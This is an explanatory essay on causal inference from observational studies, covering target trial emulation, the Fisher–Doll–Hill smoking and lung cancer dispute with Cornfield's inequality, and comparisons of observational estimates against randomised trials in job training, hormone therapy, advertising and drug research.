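The statistician Harold Dorn suggested in 1953 that anyone planning an observational study should ask how they would do it as a controlled experiment. Miguel Hernán and James Robins turned this advice into a method called target trial emulation. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe its two steps. The researcher first writes the protocol of the target trial, the randomised trial that would answer her question. The protocol specifies who could take part, which treatments they would get, when follow-up would begin and end, and which outcomes and comparisons matter. She then imitates each part of the protocol as closely as she can with existing records. According to *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, if she succeeds, the only unavoidable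 difference from the target trial is that nobody assigned the treatments at random.

Writing the protocol prevents some errors unrelated to confounding. In a trial, each patient becomes eligible, gets an assignment and enters follow-up at the same moment, called time zero. Researchers working with records can easily separate these events by mistake.

Suppose doctors randomly choose 100 of 200 cancer patients to have surgery three months after diagnosis, and the surgery has no effect. In each group of 100, 20 patients die in the first three months and 40 more die by the end of the year, a death rate of 60%. A researcher who knows only which patients had surgery would put 80 patients in the surgery group, of whom 40 died, a rate of 50%. She would add the 20 who died while waiting to the other group, where 80 of 120 patients died, a rate of 67%. The surgery appears to save lives because patients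 had to survive the three-month wait, which epidemiologists call immortal time, to get it.

One solution is to enter every patient twice, once under each plan, because the records on the day of diagnosis don't show which plan a patient will follow. The 40 early deaths then count under both plans. At three months, the researcher stops following each copy whose treatment no longer matches its plan. This leaves 80 patients under each plan, and she counts each of them twice to make up for the 80 she dropped. Each plan then has 40 + 2 × 40 = 120 deaths among 200 patients, which gives the correct rate of 60%. With real records, weights like this one have to allow for differences between the patients she keeps and those she drops.

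These errors can be large. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which an analysis with immortal time made the treatment appear to cut the death rate by 44%. When the researchers imitated a trial design, the estimated death rate was 12% higher with treatment, and the confidence interval included no effect. Such errors are also common. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, report that 70% of a sample of 200 observational drug studies published in 2022 had at least one bias caused by the study's design.

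A study described as a target trial emulation may still be poorly done or poorly reported. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials*, a review of 200 such studies, found that they often left out necessary information. In 2025, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues published a 21-item checklist called TARGET in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. Under the checklist, researchers should set out each part of the target trial and how they emulated it, state their assumptions about confounding, and test how much the results depend on their choices. The guidance also advises against the phrase "emulated trial", which might lead readers to think that patients were randomised. Lumbard (2025), in *Raising the bar for causal inference*, announced that PLOS Medicine would ask researchers reporting new target trial emulations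 to follow the checklist.

### The motto as a rule of design

Authors following the TARGET checklist should describe the treatments they compare in enough detail for someone to carry them out, including the dose, the duration and the reasons a patient may stop. If they compare a treatment with "usual care", they have to say what that would consist of. Holland asked for something similar, but as part of a theory of causation rather than as an instruction to researchers. Authors could meet the requirement with "a weekly injection of semaglutide" once they added the dose and duration, but not with "a BMI of 25", because nobody can prescribe a BMI without also choosing a way to reach it.

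As with Holland's "in principle", the trial does not have to be one that anybody could run. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* (2026) is based on a hypothetical trial that would randomly assign people to attend religious services. The paper acknowledges that such a trial would be neither feasible nor ethical, but describing it made clear which two conditions were being compared.

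The motto is easier to defend in this form. Pearl could still say that body weight has an effect of its own without contradicting the checklist. The checklist only requires researchers who want to advise doctors or governments to estimate the effect of something doctors or governments could do. The drawback is that questions about mechanisms, such as how much of semaglutide's benefit comes from weight loss, do not fit the format easily.

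Researchers also disagree about which trial to write down. Hansford and colleagues limit the target trial to variables available in the records. In *The Ideal Trial*, Moreno-Betancur, Wijesuriya and Carlin (2026) start from a perfect experiment, in which a representative sample of patients all follow their assigned treatment. They say it is still unclear how the target trial should relate to this ideal. A trial designed around the records is easier to imitate, but it may answer a slightly different question from the one patients are asking.

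Even with a careful protocol, researchers still have to deal with confounding, and Hansford and colleagues say that doing so requires "unverifiable assumptions". In the hospital where doctors secretly favoured fit patients, a researcher could complete all 21 items of the checklist and still report that a useless treatment raised recovery by 10 points. But she would have had to state her assumption that there was no unmeasured confounding, and a doctor from that hospital who read her paper could tell her that it was false.

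## Smoking and lung cancer

Nobody has randomly assigned people to smoke for decades to see whether they get lung cancer. The researchers who argued in the 1950s that smoking causes the disease had to assume that smokers and non-smokers did not differ in some unrecorded way that explained their different risks. Fisher thought this assumption was unjustified. Scientists now agree that smoking causes lung cancer, mainly on the basis of observational studies.

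### Doll and Hill's hospital study

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably explained part of the increase. The two main suspected causes of the rest were tobacco and air pollution from cars, tarred roads and coal fires.

Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, used a case-control design, which starts with people who already have a disease and compares their past with that of similar people who don't. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals and 709 patients without cancer, matched to the first group by sex, age and, where possible, hospital. Anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker.

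| Patients | With lung cancer | With other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had smoked | 647 | 622 |
| Men who had never smoked | 2 | 27 |
| Women who had smoked | 41 | 28 |
| Women who had never smoked | 19 | 32 |

Almost every man smoked, so the difference is easiest to see in the odds. There were about 324 smokers for every non-smoker among the men with lung cancer and 23 among the male control patients, which gives an odds ratio of 14. This estimate is very imprecise because only two men with lung cancer had never smoked. For women the odds ratio was about 2.5. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, as long as the control patients smoke about as much as the general population.

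The interviewers usually knew which patients had lung cancer, so they might have recorded more smoking for them. Doll and Hill checked for this by looking at 209 patients whom the interviewers had believed to have lung cancer, but whose diagnosis turned out to be wrong. These patients' recorded smoking habits were like those of the other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' expectations do not seem to have affected the answers.

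Doll and Hill recognised that smoking and lung cancer might have a common cause. They dismissed this because they could not think of anything that would lead people to smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later. This was the weakest part of their argument, since there might have been a common cause they had not thought of.

### The British doctors

Patients in a case-control study have to remember what they smoked years ago. In 1951, Doll and Hill began a cohort study, in which researchers record people's habits and then see who becomes ill. They wrote to doctors throughout the United Kingdom, and about two thirds of the men gave usable replies. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reports that 1,052 of these 34,439 men died of lung cancer over the next 50 years.

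| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 men a year, adjusted for age | Ratio to lifelong non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 0.17 | 1 |
| Former cigarette smoker | 0.68 | 4 |
| 1–14 cigarettes a day | 1.31 | 8 |
| 15–24 cigarettes a day | 2.33 | 14 |
| 25 or more a day | 4.17 | 25 |

The smokers also drank more than the non-smokers, and their death rate from accidents, injuries and poisoning was 1.6 times as high. Doll and colleagues thought that smoking itself explained few of these deaths, although two men died in fires after smoking in bed. The ratio of 1.6 gives a rough idea of how much smokers' other habits and willingness to take risks can affect a death rate. For lung cancer, the ratio for all current cigarette smokers was about 15.

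### Fisher's objection

*Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959) reprints letters and lectures Fisher had written since 1957. He agreed that the association deserved further investigation but objected to public warnings that treated the matter as settled. He offered two other explanations. The early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke, or genes might influence both smoking and the risk of lung cancer. If the genetic explanation were correct, ignorability would fail, and smokers would have had just as much lung cancer if they had never smoked.

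Fisher supported the genetic explanation with data on twins. Among German men, smoking habits differed distinctly in 12 of 51 pairs of identical twins (24%) and 16 of 31 pairs of fraternal twins (52%). In a mostly female British sample, 23 of the 27 pairs of identical twins who had grown up apart had similar smoking habits. This was reasonable evidence that genes affect smoking, but Fisher had no data showing that the same genes affect lung cancer.

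The physician Robert McCurdy replied to Fisher that heavier smokers had more lung cancer and that people who gave up smoking had less. Fisher answered that these facts were "only reiteration of the main association to be explained". He suggested that genes that cause a strong craving for tobacco might also raise the risk of cancer, and that people who stop might have the genes of light smokers. His logic was sound, because the people in these studies had chosen how much to smoke and whether to stop.

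Fisher also pointed out that, among patients who smoked in the 1950 study, 62% of those with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67% of the control patients. He wrote that anyone who concluded from an association that cigarettes cause cancer should also conclude that inhaling prevents it. Doll and Hill had reported this anomaly themselves. When they compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients in the study, allowing for age and sex, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

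Fisher admitted that genes could not explain the rapid rise in lung cancer. He argued that smoking could not explain it either, because smoking had increased more among women while lung cancer had increased faster among men. But Doll and Hill had already pointed out that most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had only recently started.

### Was smoking an attribute or a cause?

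Holland cited this dispute as an example of how hard it can be to tell an attribute from a cause. If Fisher was right, smoking might only be a sign of a person's genes. Holland thought McCurdy's points about dose and quitting mattered because they emphasised that smoking, unlike a genotype, is an activity that people can increase, reduce or stop.

People can stop smoking, which is a good reason to say that smoking satisfies the motto, but Fisher had not denied that it does. On his hypothesis, smoking is a possible treatment that has no effect on lung cancer, so each person u would have the same outcome with or without it, Yt(u) = Yc(u). Being able to stop smoking does not show that stopping protects people. Fisher and his critics both understood the causal claim but disagreed about the evidence for it.

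Fisher's objection also works in Holland's model, even though Holland might not have counted genes as a cause. It requires only that people who would get lung cancer whether or not they smoked are more likely to smoke.

### Cornfield's inequality

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) and answered the main objections to it. In response to the genetic hypothesis, they calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the association.

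Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer and that a single hidden factor, such as a gene, is responsible for the whole association. Let p₁ be the proportion of smokers who have the factor and p₀ the proportion of non-smokers who have it. People with the factor have a risk a of lung cancer, and people without it have a smaller risk b. Since smoking does nothing, these risks are the same for smokers and non-smokers. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' risk is therefore

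R = [b + p₁(a − b)] / [b + p₀(a − b)]

If b were zero, R would equal p₁/p₀. Adding the same positive number to the top and bottom of a ratio greater than 1 brings it closer to 1, so for any b

R ≤ p₁/p₀

The studies available in 1959 found that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. To explain this difference, the hidden factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If half of all smokers had it, no more than one non-smoker in 18 could have it. A factor exactly nine times as common would be enough only if nobody without it ever got lung cancer.

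The factor would also have to increase the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold. The smokers' risk is at most a and the non-smokers' risk is at least b, so R is at most a/b.

Until 1959, a critic could defend the genetic hypothesis by pointing out that nobody had ruled it out. From then on, the critic also had to explain how genes could differ so much between smokers and non-smokers, and Fisher's twin data showed nothing close to a ninefold difference. Cornfield and colleagues knew of no factor that was strong enough. Their inequality does not rule one out, and several weaker factors could in theory combine to have the same effect.

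The inequality also provides an answer to Fisher's challenge about inhaling. The 1950 figures imply that the odds of lung cancer were about 1.3 times as high among smokers who did not inhale as among those who did. A hidden factor only 1.3 times as common among non-inhalers could explain this, so one can consistently accept that smoking causes cancer and doubt that inhaling prevents it.

The statistician Joseph Berkson also suggested that the cohort studies might have started with unusually healthy non-smokers. The reply in the 1959 review was that, if that were the whole explanation, the difference in death rates should have shrunk as the studies went on, but the association with lung cancer became stronger (Zwahlen, 2009, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*).

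### Sensitivity analysis

Cornfield's calculation was an early example of what is now called sensitivity analysis, which measures how far an assumption would have to fail before a conclusion changed. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, apply the idea to a 1964 study by E. Cuyler Hammond, who matched 36,975 men who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day with similar men who had never smoked regularly. According to *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026), only one man died of lung cancer in 122 of the pairs, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. The ratio of 110 to 12 is 9.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 to 18.3. Even at the bottom of that range, a hidden factor would have to be five times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to explain the result.

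A popular modern measure is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017 and which *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) links to Cornfield's inequality. For a risk ratio R greater than 1,

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor must have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed risk ratio R, if the two associations are equally strong. For R = 9, the E-value is about 17.5. This is higher than Cornfield's figure of nine because a factor nine times as common among smokers would be enough only if its effect on cancer were unlimited. For R = 1.5, the E-value is only 2.4.

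Whether such a factor is likely depends on how people came to get the treatment. Zhang and Small discuss a study of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier. The study included only drivers who were not responsible for the crash, so chance largely determined who suffered a loss. About 31% of the bereaved had recently been unable to shake off low spirits on at least three days in a week, compared with 10% of similar people who had not had such a loss. The lower end of the confidence interval for the difference was 6 percentage points. A hidden factor could easily produce a difference of that size in many studies, but is less likely to have done so in this one. By contrast, Linus Pauling found that cancer patients who took vitamin C lived much longer, but randomised trials later failed to confirm this.

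### Hill's nine considerations

In 1965, Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. As Cox and Wermuth note, he meant them as guidelines, not strict criteria. Some of them help rule out confounding, while others address different doubts.

| Consideration | What to ask | Does it help to rule out confounding? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | Yes, because a hidden factor would have to be at least as strong |
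| Consistency | Do other studies find it in other populations? | Somewhat, if the populations probably have different confounders |
| Specificity | Is the exposure associated only with this disease? | Yes, because a general difference in health would affect other diseases too |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | No, but it helps to rule out the disease causing the exposure |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? | Only weakly, because the confounder may also increase with exposure |
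| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the disease? | Yes, unless people choose for themselves whether to stop |
| Plausibility, coherence and analogy | Does the claim fit what scientists already know? | Only indirectly |

The evidence on smoking was strong and consistent. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes the evidence behind the US government's 1964 report, including seven cohort studies. In these studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 4.9 to 20.2 times the rate of non-smokers, and at 10.8 times the rate overall.

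Specificity was more of a problem. Holland thought specificity made independence between treatment and potential outcomes more believable. In 1950 Doll and Hill had found no association between smoking and the other diseases they examined, but the cohort studies later linked smoking to many causes of death. Hill did not think a lack of specificity counted heavily against a causal claim. That is reasonable for smoking, because smoke contains many harmful substances and the blood carries them throughout the body.

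Cox and Wermuth also report that when William Cochran asked Fisher how to get causal answers from observational studies, Fisher told him, "Make your theories elaborate." One way to do this is to look for several kinds of evidence that a theory would explain. The theory that smoking causes lung cancer explained the effects of dose and quitting, the higher rate of the disease among men, and much of its rise over time. The genetic theory could explain dose and quitting only with extra assumptions about genes, and it could not explain the rise at all.

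### Later tests of Fisher's hypothesis

Identical twins have the same genes, so if genes explained the whole association, a twin who smoked would be no more likely to get lung cancer than an identical twin who did not. In a 2017 study of Nordic twins, Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues found that in identical pairs where only one twin had ever smoked, the smoker's rate of lung cancer was 5.4 times the other twin's (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0). The ratio was about the same in fraternal pairs, 5.0, although it should have been higher if genetic differences were producing much of the association.

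Fisher was right that some genes affect both smoking and lung cancer. Zhang and Small describe a 2012 study by VanderWeele and colleagues of variants in 15q25.1, a region of chromosome 15. These variants affect how people smoke, and also the risk of lung cancer among people who smoke the same amount. But having two copies of the risk variant instead of none multiplied the odds of lung cancer by only 1.7. Since R cannot exceed a/b, this variant alone could not make smokers' risk more than about 1.7 times that of non-smokers, even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any.

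Researchers cannot ethically assign people to smoke, but they can randomly assign smokers to get help quitting. Nicholas Anthonisen and colleagues did this with 5,887 smokers who had early lung disease. After five years, about 22% of those offered a quitting programme had stopped, compared with 5% of the others. Over roughly 14 years, the death rate from all causes was 8.8 per 1,000 people a year in the group offered help and 10.4 in the other group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Because the groups were assigned at random, genes cannot explain this difference.

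The trial was too small to establish that the programme reduced deaths from lung cancer in particular. Among the British doctors, former smokers had a lower risk of lung cancer than current smokers. If quitting reduces the risk by that much, the programme should have reduced lung cancer deaths by about 12%, since it persuaded only about 16 more people in every 100 to quit. Only about 240 people in the trial died of lung cancer, so chance could easily have hidden a reduction of that size.

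### Why smoking was an unusually clear case

Smoking research shows that scientists can establish a causal claim without randomly assigning the treatment. No single study was enough. Doll and Hill's interviews could not rule out a common cause, and Cornfield's inequality would have meant little if the association had come from biased interviews or badly chosen controls. The case became convincing because several kinds of study gave consistent results and each alternative explanation either failed a test or was too weak to explain the association.

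The size of smoking's effect made confounding much easier to rule out. Suppose researchers find that people with some other habit have only 1.2 times the risk of a disease that people without it have. If 60% of people with the habit and 26% of people without it had a gene that multiplied the risk by 1.7, the gene alone would produce that ratio. A confounder as weak as the one that failed to support Fisher's hypothesis could then explain the whole result.

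Researchers also had unusually good data. Lung cancer is rare among non-smokers, people can report roughly how much they smoke, and many smokers continue for decades. Cox and Wermuth note Doll's 2002 warning that inferring causes from epidemiological studies requires considerable care when the effect is modest.

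## How observational estimates compare with randomised trials

Researchers usually cannot tell from an observational study's own data whether ignorability holds. But when a randomised trial has tested the same treatment, they can check the observational estimate against the trial's. They have done this for job training, hormone therapy, advertising, and many drugs and cancer treatments. Some observational estimates came very close to the trial estimates, while others had the wrong sign.

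### Job training

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave temporary jobs and counselling to Americans with poor employment prospects, such as former prisoners and women on welfare. Its administrators chose at random which qualified applicants got a place. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used the random assignment to estimate that the programme raised men's average earnings in 1978 by $886. He then compared the 297 trained men with men from two national surveys instead of the control group, as economists without an experiment had to do.

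| Method | Panel Study of Income Dynamics | Current Population Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in 1978 earnings | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth, 1975–78 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Difference in earnings growth, adjusted for age | −$749 | $195 |
| Adjusted for all recorded variables | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The plain differences are so large because the trainees had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while the men in the surveys had earned $14,000 to $19,000. Comparing growth in earnings brought the estimates closer to $886, but an economist would have had good reasons to distrust them. The trainees were younger, so their earnings would probably have grown faster anyway. People also tend to enter training after an unusually bad year, and their earnings then recover with or without it. In the experiment, the control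 group's earnings rose by about $2,000.

LaLonde also examined whether economists could have identified the accurate estimates by checking for an "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the programme could have had one. This test ruled out many of the inaccurate estimates, but not all. One comparison group of women on welfare passed the test because its 1975 earnings were almost the same as those of the female trainees, yet it gave an estimate about $2,100 higher than the experimental result of $851.

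*Labour by Design* describes how findings like these led economists to put less effort into statistical corrections and more into finding good comparison groups, as Card and Krueger did with restaurants in Pennsylvania.

Dehejia and Wahba (1999) were more optimistic in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*. They used the propensity score, the probability that a person with given covariates gets the treatment. If ignorability holds, comparing people with the same score removes the confounding from all those covariates at once. Dehejia and Wahba discarded survey members whose scores were below the lowest trainee's score, including 12,611 of the 15,992 men in the Current Population Survey. They also limited the trainees to 185 men whose 1974 earnings were known. For these men, the experimental estimate was $1,794, and the propensity score estimates ranged from $1,473 to $1,774.

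This success depended on having two years of past earnings. When Dehejia and Wahba left out the 1974 figures, some of their estimates from the Panel Study fell below zero. In *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd found that the results were highly sensitive to which variables and trainees were included.

Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, applied ten methods, including recent ones based on machine learning, to the same data. They first removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group, which made positivity more plausible. The ten methods then gave largely similar estimates. With comparison data from the Current Population Survey, these were also close to the experimental estimate of $1,911 for the remaining trainees. With the Panel Study, the experimental estimate for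 the remaining trainees was $306, and the observational estimates were all negative, though too imprecise to rule out chance.

A test on 1975 earnings also weakens the case for the estimates from the Current Population Survey. All the observational methods implied that the programme had substantially reduced the trainees' earnings that year, before it began. Without the experiment, a researcher would have had no good reason to trust the estimates that turned out to be right. The average estimates also concealed large errors about who benefited. Before Imbens and Xu removed the poorly matched people, the observational estimates for different kinds of trainee ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment.

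Imbens and Xu contrast this with a study of Massachusetts lottery players, which used earnings from six years before the win and passed the same kind of test. They conclude that modern methods can be highly credible when such tests support ignorability, but not otherwise. LaLonde's group of women on welfare gives reason for some caution about even this conclusion, because the estimate for that group passed one test and was still wrong.

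### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The Nurses' Health Study has followed a large group of American nurses since 1976. Its researchers reported that women taking hormones after menopause had about 40% less coronary heart disease than women who had never done so. Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, notes that several other observational studies in the 1980s and 1990s also found a lower risk. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of more than 16,000 women, contradicted these findings. In the trial's final analysis, the rate of coronary heart disease was 24% higher with oestrogen and progestin than with a placebo, and the increase was largest in the first year.

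One explanation is that healthier or wealthier women were more likely to take hormones. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* (2005) mentions a study in which adjusting for socioeconomic status brought the observational results close to those of the trials. But the women in the Nurses' Health Study were all nurses, so they probably varied less in social class than the general population.

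Another explanation is that the trial followed women from the day they started treatment, whereas many hormone users in the observational studies had already been taking hormones for years. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting were no longer among the healthy long-term users.

Suppose 1,000 women start taking hormones and 1,000 similar women do not. The figures are invented.

| | Heart attacks in years 1–2 | Heart attacks in years 3–6 | Total |
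|---|---|---|---|
| Started hormones | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Did not start | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Over the six years, hormones cause four extra heart attacks and make some of the others happen sooner. A researcher who enrols women at the end of year 2, and only those who have not had a heart attack, would find 24 later heart attacks among 960 users (2.5%) and 40 among 980 non-users (4.1%). Hormones would appear to reduce the risk by 39%, even if the two groups had been identical at the start.

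In 2008, Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study to avoid this problem. They treated it as a series of trials, each comparing women who had just started taking oestrogen and progestin with women who had not. Women who started had a 42% higher rate of heart disease in the first two years (95% confidence interval from 8% lower to 120% higher) and a 4% lower rate over the whole follow-up (22% lower to 18% higher). The reanalysis no longer showed the apparent 40% protection, although it involved no new trial and no newly measured confounder.

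Hernán and colleagues attributed most of the remaining difference from the trial to length of follow-up and time since menopause. Women in the trial were typically older than those in the cohort when they started treatment. In the reanalysis, women who started within ten years of menopause seemed to do better than those who started later, though chance could explain this. If the effect depends on age, the trial and cohort estimates could both be correct for the women studied.

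The reanalysis is good evidence that much of the original error came from the comparison and not from confounding. It is weaker evidence that researchers would have got the right answer in advance, because Hernán and colleagues already knew the trial's results. We also can't judge from one famous failure how often such studies fail. Tai, Grey and Bolland (2014), in *Results of Observational Studies*, counted 2,007 associations in the abstracts of papers from the Nurses' Health Study alone.

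### Advertising on Facebook

Facebook can randomly choose which users are eligible to see an advertisement, then count how many people in each group buy the product. Advertisers often skip the experiment and compare people who saw the advertisement with people who did not. In 2019, Brett Gordon and colleagues checked such comparisons against 15 of Facebook's experiments and found that the comparisons often gave very different results from the experiments, even after adjusting for many user characteristics.

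In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They measured lift, the percentage by which an advertisement increases an outcome among those who see it. One observational method compared users with similar propensity scores. The other, double machine learning, predicted who would see the advertisement and who would respond, then combined the predictions to estimate the effect. The table gives the median lifts.

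| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser using the better of the two observational methods would typically have thought the advertisements produced about five times as many purchases as they did.

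The error is so large because Facebook does not show advertisements to people at random. It auctions each advertising space, and the winner depends partly on how likely the user is to respond. The people who see an advertisement for shoes were therefore likely to buy shoes anyway. They also have to be online to see it, and people who spend more time online may buy more there.

Gordon and colleagues had Facebook's own estimates of how likely users were to respond, but not a complete record of the information the system had at each auction. They concluded that the problem was more with the data than with the statistical models. In support, they cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built his own system for bidding on advertising space and kept the details of every bid. With those records, he accurately recovered the result of an experiment.

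The observational estimates were better when a smaller share of users had seen the advertisement. In these experiments, 77% of the eligible users saw it at least once, so relatively few were left for comparison, and they may have been unusual. This is a milder form of the problem that arises when positivity fails.

### Thirty-two drug trials

The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested whether researchers could reproduce drug trials with records from American health insurers. Wang and Schneeweiss report the results for 32 trials in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023). The team designed a study to emulate each trial and registered the protocol before comparing outcomes. They used more than 100 characteristics to match patients who started one drug with similar patients who started another.

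Most of these trials reported a hazard ratio, the rate of an event in the treatment group divided by the rate in the control group. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for serious cardiovascular events was 0.87, a reduction of 13%. A crude comparison in the insurance records gave 0.57, and matching removed most of the error, giving 0.82. In IMPACT, a trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85, but the records gave 1.13 even after matching, which made a helpful treatment look harmful.

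Across the trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. A high correlation alone does not show that the estimates are accurate, since it could be perfect even if every hazard ratio from the records were 20% too low. The team therefore also checked whether each estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval, and it did for 66% of all the trials and 88% of those imitated closely.

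Even when a trial and an observational study are both unbiased and answer the same question, random error will sometimes put the observational estimate outside the trial's interval. If the two are equally precise, the estimate will fall inside about 83% of the time. If the observational study is much larger, the figure approaches 95%. The result for the close imitations is therefore about what we would expect without any confounding, although 16 trials are too few to rule confounding out.

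A more serious objection is that the team divided the imitations into close and less close after seeing the results, so they might unintentionally have chosen criteria that fitted the successes. The criteria do have a reasonable basis. For example, some trials required patients to stop a drug they had been taking before randomisation. If stopping it makes people ill, the trial partly measures the effect of withdrawal, an effect that does not arise in the same way when doctors prescribe a new drug in ordinary practice.

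In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, Heyard and colleagues identified three features that best explained the disagreements: this kind of withdrawal, treatments that began in hospital, and drugs that took a long time to work. Insurance records often omit drugs given in hospital, and patients in ordinary practice may stop taking a slow-acting drug before it can help. Because there were only 29 trials and several possible explanations, some of these patterns could be due to chance.

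For two of the 32 trials, the team completed its analysis before the trial's results were published. The hazard ratios from the records were 0.91 and 1.35, and those from the trials were 0.98 and 1.28. Both predictions were close, though the trial that gave 1.28 was too small to be a demanding test.

### Averages across many comparisons

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 comparisons between a published trial and an observational study designed to imitate it. For each one, they divided the observational study's result by the trial's to get a ratio of ratios, which is 1 when the two agree. The average was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.03).

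The observational studies were therefore about right on average, but this is little help to someone relying on a single study. If one study overestimates a risk ratio by 50% and another underestimates it by a third, their average ratio of ratios is 1 on the log scale, which statisticians normally use. In the 106 comparisons, the correlation between observational and trial estimates was only 0.58, and about four in ten observational estimates differed from the trial's by 20% or more.

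The review provides a partial test of RCT-DUPLICATE's explanation for its failures. Wang and colleagues applied nearly the same criteria for a close imitation of a trial to a wider set of studies. The difference between the observational and trial results could be due to chance in 54 of 62 close imitations (87%) and 30 of the other 44 (68%). This supports the idea that design matters, although 29 of the comparisons came from RCT-DUPLICATE.

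Older reviews found similar averages for studies that were not designed to imitate a particular trial. Wang and colleagues cite a Cochrane review by Andrew Anglemyer and colleagues, in which the average ratio of ratios was 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.22). *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (2021) reports a median of 0.92 across 29 reviews of drug studies. But in 43% of the individual comparisons the difference counted as "extreme", and in almost 18% the observational and trial results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

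Knowing the trial's result beforehand may also make observational studies look better than they are. Only about a third of the studies in the 2026 review had a publicly registered protocol, so in the rest, researchers could have tried several analyses and published the one that agreed with the trial. Lars Hemkens and colleagues looked instead at observational studies published before the corresponding trials. These studies overstated the benefit of treatment, with an average ratio of ratios of 1.31 for deaths (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.65). There were only 16 comparisons, and the observational studies had not imitated a trial's design, so not knowing the trial results is only one possible reason they did worse.

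The results for cancer treatments are less encouraging. Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, tried to reproduce 141 trials with a national cancer registry. After they adjusted for the patients' recorded characteristics, the correlation between the registry estimates and the trials' results was only 0.26. The estimates fell within the trial's confidence interval 70% of the time, but many of the trials were small and had wide intervals.

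The registry lacked information that doctors use to choose treatments, such as laboratory results and how well patients managed everyday activities. Fitness may have been an unmeasured confounder, as in the hospital where doctors favoured fit patients. The registry also did not record which chemotherapy drugs patients received, so Kumar and colleagues could not always compare the same treatments as the trial. They looked for features of the trials that would predict whether the registry and trial results agreed, and found none.

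### Do most correlations mislead?

Wang and colleagues think that disagreements between trials and their observational imitations come mainly from differences in design, not from an inherent weakness of observational research. The writer Gwern Branwen is more pessimistic in *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*. He cites a 1987 study by Thomas Fraker and Rebecca Maynard, who compared observational and experimental estimates for job programmes. None of the 12 observational estimates for one group was reasonably close to the experimental result, and only 4 of 12 were close for another.

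Branwen proposes a general reason for such failures. In economics and biology, almost everything is connected through a large network of causes, so almost any two variables are correlated. He suspects that as a network grows, correlated pairs multiply faster than pairs in which one variable causes the other, in which case most correlations would come from shared causes.

A simple network shows how this could happen. Suppose one variable affects two others, each of those affects two more, and so on. With 7 variables there are 21 pairs, and in 10 of them one variable is a direct or indirect cause of the other. With 31 variables there are 465 pairs, but in only 98 does one variable cause the other. The variables in the remaining 367 pairs are correlated only because they share a cause.

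The result depends on the shape of the network. If each variable affects only the next one in a chain, then one variable causes the other in every pair, however long the chain. Branwen admits that he cannot prove his claim about real networks. He gives a plausible reason to expect many misleading correlations, but estimating the proportion that are misleading requires evidence.

He also writes that even the best correlational research "still struggles to outperform a coin flip" in predicting experiments, which is too strong for the medical studies. Even in the cancer registry, where the correlation was poor, Kumar and colleagues did much better than a coin flip at identifying the better treatment when the trial had clearly favoured one. In 49 such trials, their adjusted analysis significantly favoured the same treatment 30 times and the other only once.

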